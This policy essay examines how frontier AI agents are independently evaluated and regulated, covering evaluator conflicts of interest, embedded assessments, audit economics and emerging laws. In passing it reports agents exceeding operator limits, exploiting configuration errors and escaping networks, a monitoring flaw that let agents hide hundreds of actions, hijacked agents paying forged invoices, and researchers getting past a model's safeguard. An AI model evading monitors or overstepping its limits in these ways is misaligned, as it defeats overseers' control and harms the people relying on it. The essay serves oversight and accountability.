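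In applying the standard, SecureBio reports which versions of a model it had, for how long, and whether better access might have changed its judgement of the risk. It also reports any funding, and never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, recommends similar disclosures, including who the auditor is, what resources it had and who reviewed the work.

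*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its employment question covers only simultaneous work, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Colemanlearned of the talks from the assessment's own disclosures, but the standard question had not revealed them.

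AEF-1 also does little to keep an evaluator from being influenced by the hope of being invited back. METR acknowledged this incentive in its own case when it disclosed, according to NPR, that its work with unreleased models and free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR takes no other payment from the companies or their employees and controls its own methods. But it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of the people on the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

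METR has sometimes needed permission for its public statements as well. In June, METR (2026) noted at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI had given METR a version of the model without its usual restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning. METR may not have been able to do the work without accepting those terms. Because METR disclosed them, readers can discount the report, though they can't tell by how much.

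### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced the first embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer. It chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access similar to employees'. This should largely solve the access problem, but Accenture has other business with Anthropic, which makes its evaluation harder to trust.

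Anthropic and Accenture formed a separate commercial partnership in December 2025, creating an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses trust Claude, and its evaluators could damage that trust. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed this.

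Financial auditors have faced the same conflict. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and American law now bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. An outsider can't tell whether Accenture's evaluators softened a finding to protect the larger contract, though they may do excellent work, and a large firm has a reputation to lose if they don't.

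### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took a different approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would work inside the company. Two of them describe their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

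| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; test results; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
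| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

OpenAI controls much of the assessors' contact with its staff. It offers Apollo and Transluce conversations with researchers who can provide context. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches them, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

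Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the point independently or gets a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because a developer's newest and most capable model is often used only internally at first. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone with authority over the company will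 see the withheld results.

These terms improve on an arrangement OpenAI tested that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found, among other flaws, a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The exercise was evidently useful to OpenAI, but less useful to outsiders because they could check neither the findings nor the repairs.

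### "Employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

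Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may have a grievance over his firing, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach, so he knows how evaluators' access works. Mother Jones made similar criticisms and disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

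OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

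This answer supports the programme as a first step, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept the promise. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, although the details are not final. OpenAI has described the access it provides as meeting the needs of each assessment. That standard is reasonable for a consultant with a defined task, but less suitable for an evaluator looking for problems nobody has thought of, who cannot know in advance which records will matter.

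### Where the programme meets the evaluators' own conditions

Two months earlier, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had set out five conditions in a letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories included Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, who signed in a personal capacity.

1. **Independence.** Evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire is harder to classify. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reports, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, also invested in Goodfire in April 2025.
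2. **Several evaluators.** Developers should bring in different kinds of expertise and let readers see where evaluators disagree. OpenAI has four assessors with different specialities, which is better than one. But they have mostly separate tasks, so they will seldom give competing answers to the same question. None has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.
3. **Transparency.** The Forum accepts temporary redactions to protect a few important interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the board committee. But "other non-public information" is a broader ground for redaction, and the ban on publishing results about internal models conflicts with the condition.
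4. **Protection from retaliation.** The Forum wants safeguards against lawsuits and funding that will survive a critical report. Transluce's published terms provide a route for appeals but no such safeguards. Since it takes no fee, OpenAI can't cut its pay, but could offer it less access next time.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same systems, data and office space as senior employees who do comparable work, and be able to speak to staff candidly and alone. The programme does not meet this condition. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the three dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not they were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

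Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is almost the opposite. It gives the access that the Forum asks for, but to an evaluator that does significant other business with Anthropic. The Forum's members have an interest too, because they would benefit from conditions that favour specialist evaluators over consulting firms. Still, the letter is a useful standard, because the evaluators wrote it before most of them knew what terms OpenAI would offer.

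### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, in western India. The state required some industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

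The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system and kept the rest on the old one for comparison. The new system assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers also did back-checks, returning to some plants without the auditor to repeat a random selection of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed their readings were accurate.

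Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The true figure was 59%. Many auditors had written down readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

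The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in pollution readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate reports. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI too, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for future work has some reason to please it, even if everyone involved is honest. But there is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR and Redwood have published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The greater danger is probably that an evaluator agrees to a narrow question or describes a doubtful result too gently.

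Central payment would help less than it did in Gujarat. METR and Transluce already refuse fees, but they still need the developer's permission to see its unreleased models. A central fund would stop developers from influencing evaluators through payment, but they could still do so through access unless someone else decided what evaluators may see.

Back-checks are also harder for agents than for chimneys, where a second engineer can measure the smoke again and compare the result with a legal limit. Suppose one evaluator reports that an agent broke a rule in 10 of 500 runs, and a second finds 20 violations in another 500. If the true rate was the same for both, a gap at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time, so the second evaluator couldn't confidently accuse the first of error or dishonesty. More runs would help with common failures, and rereading the original transcripts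 could show whether the first evaluator had counted correctly, but neither would reveal what the first evaluator hadn't been allowed to test.

The effect on pollution may be the least likely to carry over to tests of AI agents. Plants knew the limit, had ways to reduce their emissions and faced a regulator that could punish them. Most tests of agents have no agreed pass mark, and developers don't yet know how to eliminate some failures, such as hijacking. More honest reporting would help customers and regulators, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent safer.

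### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes applying much the same principle to AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and support the auditing system with fees from AI companies that opted in. When a company needed an audit, the clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign the auditor. The memo compares this with financial audits of public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board under government oversight.

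The clearinghouse would assign auditors, so an evaluator would have less reason to please a developer in the hope of being chosen again. But assignment alone would not secure enough time, good access or freedom to publish. SecureBio would have had the same four days with Astra if a clearinghouse had sent it. The clearinghouse would therefore have to set minimum terms for every audit it arranged.

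One objection is that few evaluators have the necessary expertise. A specialist in biological weapons may know little about how an agent escapes a closed network, so the clearinghouse could not draw a name from a list of all auditors. It could accredit them by subject and draw from those qualified for the task. A newly assigned team would still need time to learn the developer's internal systems. Rotating evaluators every few years, instead of for every test, would save some of that time but give them longer to become friendly with the company.

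Secrecy is a more serious objection for developers. CNA reports that AI companies worry that evaluators' staff will take proprietary information to rivals. An assigned auditor might have audited a competitor the month before. Secure premises and devices that never leave them would reduce this risk, and OpenAI's summer pilot used both. A waiting period between companies would also help, but it would leave fewer evaluators available.

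Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field of AI evaluation already consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies at some point. Anka Reuel suggested that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could also do evaluations.

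Random assignment can work with a small pool of testers, provided the developer doesn't have too many vetoes. If only three organisations are qualified to test an agent and have no serious conflict of interest, a random draw still prevents the developer from choosing among them. But if the developer can reject two on security grounds, it has effectively chosen the third, so someone else would have to judge its objections. Where almost every expert has some tie, the clearinghouse could also let experts with ties advise but not judge. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with a relevant tie can join a discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

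The fees would also be voluntary, whereas in Gujarat the state required the audits. A developer that expected a good result might join to prove it to customers, while one that feared a bad result could keep hiring its own evaluators. The clearinghouse would then have the least influence over the companies that most needed it, unless large buyers or insurers rejected audits arranged by the developer, or the law did not recognize them.

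## Standards and laws that could require testing

Developers can decline to join a voluntary clearinghouse, but they have to obey a law. In 2026 governments and AI companies announced many plans for testing the most capable models and agents, and these plans differ greatly in what they would require of developers. A duty to publish would require the maker of the invoice assistant to report how often it pays forged bills, however bad the figure. A duty to be audited would require the maker to let an outsider check that figure. Only a duty to pass a test would keep the assistant off the market if it paid more than, say, 1 forged bill in 10,000.

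The effect of any of these duties depends on who writes the test, who runs it, what happens when an agent fails, and whose incentives change. A company that writes its own test can choose one its agent will pass, and a company that loses nothing when its agent fails has little reason to fix the problem.

### Voluntary work by the American government

The federal government has mostly asked companies to test, without requiring it. In January and February 2026, NIST's AI centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to help industry write technical standards for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the standards to cover testing methods, security and how agents work with one another. NIST also began a project on how an agent can prove its identity and how its owner can limit its permissions. This could help the firm with the invoice assistant, since a payment tool that recognises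 the assistant can hold it to a £500 limit. None of the work is binding, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what purchasing departments and financial supervisors expect.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ran the hijacking tests, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new term covers quite ordinary systems. The invoice assistant would meet NIST's definition of an "SI agent", which is roughly a model with scaffolding that acts towards a goal.

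In August, the White House completed a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that Trump ordered it on 2 June and that the government can invite developers to take part but cannot compel them. The tests measure capability, so a high score does not mean a model has failed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Each signatory promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure problems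 get fixed.

The one-page Accord leaves the test to the companies. It establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so a shared test may come later. For now, a company could receive a critical report and fix nothing, and nobody could sue it under the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line from the Accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

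The most detailed federal document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

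Some of these practices might have prevented that summer's incidents. Anthropic's models had reached real companies through a configuration error. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, developers should expect agents to find and exploit such errors frequently, and should route the agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They should also test their own monitors by attacking them, and have people verify the key facts of an incident.

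The document says that after an incident, a developer should check that its new controls would have caught the agent, for example by replaying what the agent did. This is the closest the document comes to setting a pass mark, but the check covers only the controls and one known incident, and the agent may find another way out. The company's leaders decide whether to start or resume work and must be satisfied with the risk, but the document does not specify how much risk is too much.

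The document's definitions may matter as much as its practices. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. An unauthorised payment could count, but not if the agent was following instructions that a thief hid in an invoice, because the definition treats an attacker's instructions as instructions. A common definition helps people count incidents the same way, but a record that used only this one would miss this kind of hijacking, which may well be the firm's biggest worry.

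NIST plans to extend this work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main guide to computer security incidents and may add a part on malfunctions and unintended actions, which can do harm even without a break-in. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. A clear division would help vendors such as HubSpot, which add their own tools to another company's model.

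As publicly described, these federal efforts offer companies a good deal of advice about running tests and containing accidents, but none specifies what test result an agent must achieve to be considered safe enough to sell.

### A private regulator, with or without the law behind it

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test frontier models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund the new body and that independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from agents. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had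 proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

Thirty days would be a big improvement on what some evaluators get now. At 150 simulated bills a day, thirty days without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 0.07%, compared with 0.5% after four days.

FINRA's power comes from federal securities law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business, so members pay their fines and follow its rules. FINRA also tests the people who sell securities. Brokers must score at least 72% on its main exam before they can do the job. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

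An AI body without such a law could still write tests, spread their cost, publish results and certify auditors. It could even fine members whose contracts allowed it, but it couldn't stop a member from leaving. For example, membership might bring a company $50 million in sales from customers who trust the body's certificate. If the company's newest agent failed the test and a three-month delay to fix it would cost $200 million, the company would make more money by leaving and releasing the agent at once.

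Hassabis thinks companies will want to take part because being tested shows that a company matters, which he calls "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Prestige may well attract companies that expect to pass, but it is less likely to keep a company in the scheme after it fails. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that when compliance is voluntary, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He says international standards for banks worked because ignoring them carried real penalties.

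OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the companies have tentatively chosen that name and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. As of late September, the companies had not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

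### An agency that could block a release

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the legal power to block unsafe models. Before an aircraft manufacturer can start selling a new airliner, it must show the FAA that the design meets the agency's safety standards, and publishing its test results isn't enough. The FAA can also ground the aircraft later if a serious fault appears.

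Under this system, a manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft that fails a test, and its rivals face the same requirement. But the FAA can rely on explicit limits on how often a catastrophic failure may occur, and on decades of investigations into why aircraft crash. An AI agency would have neither at first, and it would have the power to fail agents before there was an agreed definition of failure.

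Legal power doesn't guarantee a good inspection either. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had certified the design. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and its own staff did not fully understand new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. An AI agency would probably depend even more on developers, because few people outside the companies know how to test their systems.

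Such an agency also has little support in Washington. Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Stavros Gadinis also opposes an AI agency in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator that the White House controls.

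### What laws require

Some binding rules already exist. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts the voluntary federal process with duties under California law and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models it treats as posing "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it fail, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and often calls for outside evaluators. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no fixed score that a model must reach in testing,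 though the Commission can restrict a model that it finds too dangerous.

A separate part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. The maker must set measures and thresholds in advance and test the system against them. For most of these systems, the maker also judges whether it has complied with the rules. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed these rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

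American states have focused on making developers publish safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. From then on, they must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that publishes a terrible test result still complies with a duty to publish, though it may not if it hides the result.

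New York is also setting up its own tests. More than 80 scientists will contribute to a programme at Binghamton University, which will use the state's $500 million computing partnership to study advanced systems and advise public officials. Developers will neither write the tests nor pay the testers, which addresses two of the problems that make companies' own results hard to trust. But Engadget notes that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they can't examine a model before its release. They also can't stop a company from selling a model that does badly on the tests.

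Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond publication and provides for annual audits from 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced the models they sell now several times. An audit makes it harder for a company to publish a policy and then ignore it, but doesn't by itself set a score that the company's agents must reach. How well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see.

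Two California bills from 2025 deal with those who check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits. This is similar to Connecticut's pilot. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report misconduct by them, which might give buyers better reason to believe test results. Neither bill, as introduced, would require a developer to pass a test.

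Australia plans to go further than the American states. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier companies that wanted to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation, manage serious risks and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". That day the government also published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. But there is no draft law yet, and the government has not said which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or whether a model would have to achieve any particular result.

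Almost all these rules apply to the companies that train the most capable models, not to the smaller vendors that build on those models. A developer could comply with every rule without knowing how a vendor's invoice assistant handles a forged bill.

### The Paris call

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the broadest of these agreements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies listed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. An earlier list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has only six of these governments but one more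 company, Sakana AI. It also includes four civil society groups and says the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, although both had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed this document but not the Accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository that could include testing tools and results. This could help spread the cost of shared tests. Buyers could also compare developers more easily if all developers reported results in the same way.

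The promises about outside testing are much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could reasonably claim that its current terms for evaluators already satisfy this. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this means little in countries without such standards. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

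### The routes side by side

| Route | Who writes the test | Who runs it | What follows from failing | Which incentive changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent standards and the incident practices (voluntary) | NIST and other agencies, with advice from industry | Mostly the developer | Nothing directly | Buyers and courts can compare a company with a public standard |
| Federal hacking tests (voluntary) | Federal government | Government, with developers that take part | No automatic penalty | Developers can show officials that they cooperate |
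| White House Accord (voluntary) | Each company, until they agree on standards | Company staff and an outside auditor | A board committee should see that the problem gets fixed | Reputation |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The authority | Not settled; it would certify outside auditors | Not settled | Companies share the cost and may gain prestige |
| Amodei's federal agency (proposed) | The agency | The agency, or testers it accepts | The agency could block the release | Failing costs sales, and rivals face the same rule |
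| EU rules for general-purpose models (in force) | The developer, with a code of practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators | No fixed score; fines or restrictions for breaking the duties | Skipping tests becomes expensive |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | No penalty for a bad score alone; penalties for breaking the publication and reporting duties | Silence becomes expensive |
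| New York's testing programme | State-backed researchers | State-backed researchers | Bad publicity, and evidence for officials | Buyers get results the developer did not choose |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No common agent test | Auditors | No set score for agents | Ignoring a published policy becomes riskier |
| Australia's plan (no draft law yet) | Not settled | Independent evaluators | Penalties for non-compliance; no pass mark announced | Companies must accept evaluation to enter the market |
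| Paris call (voluntary) | Signatories, under a framework still to come | Developers and independent evaluators | Nothing anyone can yet enforce | Shared tools make tests cheaper |

Only Amodei's agency and the later stage of Hassabis's plan, neither of which exists yet, would clearly keep a model off the market for failing a test.

### Whether a common rule would help

Supporters of mandatory testing say that it would stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. In the earlier example, a company spends $5 million on testing and saves $10 million in accidents, but loses $15 million in business to rivals while it tests. If all its rivals had to wait too, it would keep that business and come out $5 million ahead.

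But a rule may not cover every rival. Suppose that a share $f$ of the $15 million in business would go to companies outside the rule. Testing then pays for itself only if

$$5 + 15f < 10$$

which means that $f$ must be less than one-third. The rule would have to cover the rivals that would otherwise take at least two-thirds of the lost business. An American law that left foreign companies free to sell untested agents in the United States might fail this condition.

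Applying the rules to every company that sells in a market avoids much of the problem. Hassabis wants the same standards for every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, and Australia plans to apply its rules to any frontier company that wants to operate there. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join EU members in requiring tests and independent audits before a company can enter their combined markets. Few developers would want to give up so many customers, but a single small country would have much less bargaining power.

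Testing requirements would be hard to apply to Chinese developers. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how a body based in America would make them submit their models. Some of these developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them. A market rule could still forbid American vendors to build products on untested Chinese models, but it could do little about a criminal who runs such a model at home.

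Opponents fear that tests would slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said when he signed the Accord. One review of up to 30 days is unlikely to decide such a contest, but several could add up. A developer that released six models a year and had to stop other work during each review would lose up to 180 days. In practice, it could probably do much of its research during the reviews. Hassabis also thinks the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. People who think the United States is in a race with China would object to that far more than to a month's delay.

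Another fear is that the largest companies will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, and Cohere signed the Paris call, so he objects to who writes the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most staff and computing power for tests, and they could afford an expensive procedure that would ruin a smaller rival. Agreements between competitors to hold back products could also raise antitrust questions. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems and give independent experts most of the board seats. These protections are sensible, but the companies would still provide most of the money.

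Politicians can also misuse a test. In June, the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use the same power against any company that became "inconvenient". An agency under the president's control could fail a model for political reasons and claim it was unsafe. A published test that outsiders can repeat would make this harder to hide.

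A required test may also make people careless. Suppose 20 of the 100 invoice assistants on sale are dangerous, and each costs its users $1 million a year. A test that catches 16 of them cuts the total loss from $20 million to $4 million. But vendors have a strong reason to train their assistants on whatever the law tests. If the test then catches only 4, the loss falls only to $16 million. Firms that trust the certificate may also raise their assistants' spending limits. If this doubles the loss from each dangerous assistant, the total becomes $32 million, compared with $20 million with no test.

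More generally, a test that catches a share $c$ of the dangerous agents reduces losses only if

$$(1-c)\times r < 1$$

where $r$ is the factor by which the loss from each remaining one grows because people trust the result. When the test catches 80% of dangerous agents, it does some good unless losses from the rest grow fivefold. When it catches 20%, an increase of only a quarter cancels the benefit.

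Regulators can try to keep $c$ high by hiding the test items and replacing them often. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a programme NIST launched in July that evaluates models on data the testers keep to themselves. Regulators can keep $r$ low by certifying an agent only for a stated use, so that a firm that removes the spending limit loses the certificate. Both steps make the test more expensive.

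### A law that needs a test and a test that needs a law

A law can't fairly require companies to pass a test until people have agreed on one. But people may never develop such a test without a law, because evaluators need access to unreleased models, somebody has to pay for the work, and companies have to report what goes wrong afterwards.

The June dispute shows what can happen when a government acts without an agreed test. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they had simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that in one case it wrote code to exploit a flaw. The government told Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. It argued that the flaw was not severe because its rivals' less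 capable models could do the same. An accepted test would have let the two sides compare Fable 5 with those models and with a limit set in advance. Instead they negotiated, and Anthropic said they had no rules, protocol or playbook to follow.

The EU's law set deadlines for makers of high-risk systems, but the technical standards they were supposed to follow were late, so the EU postponed their duties. This was probably fairer to the companies than enforcing the duties without the standards, but it also showed them that a deadline can be postponed if the tests aren't ready.

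Hassabis proposes running the tests voluntarily first and making them compulsory once they work. The Accord leaves room for a similar approach. A voluntary period would let evaluators find bad questions and scoring errors before a mistake could keep a company's product off the market. But someone has to declare the tests "effective and robust" before that period can end, and a company that expects to fail has a strong reason to say they are not. Companies with poor models may also choose not to take part, which would leave too little variation in the scores to show whether low ones predict harm. Companies would have more reason to settle on a test if a regulator would otherwise choose one after a fixed date. The EU's experience suggests that lawmakers would have to resist pressure to postpone that date.

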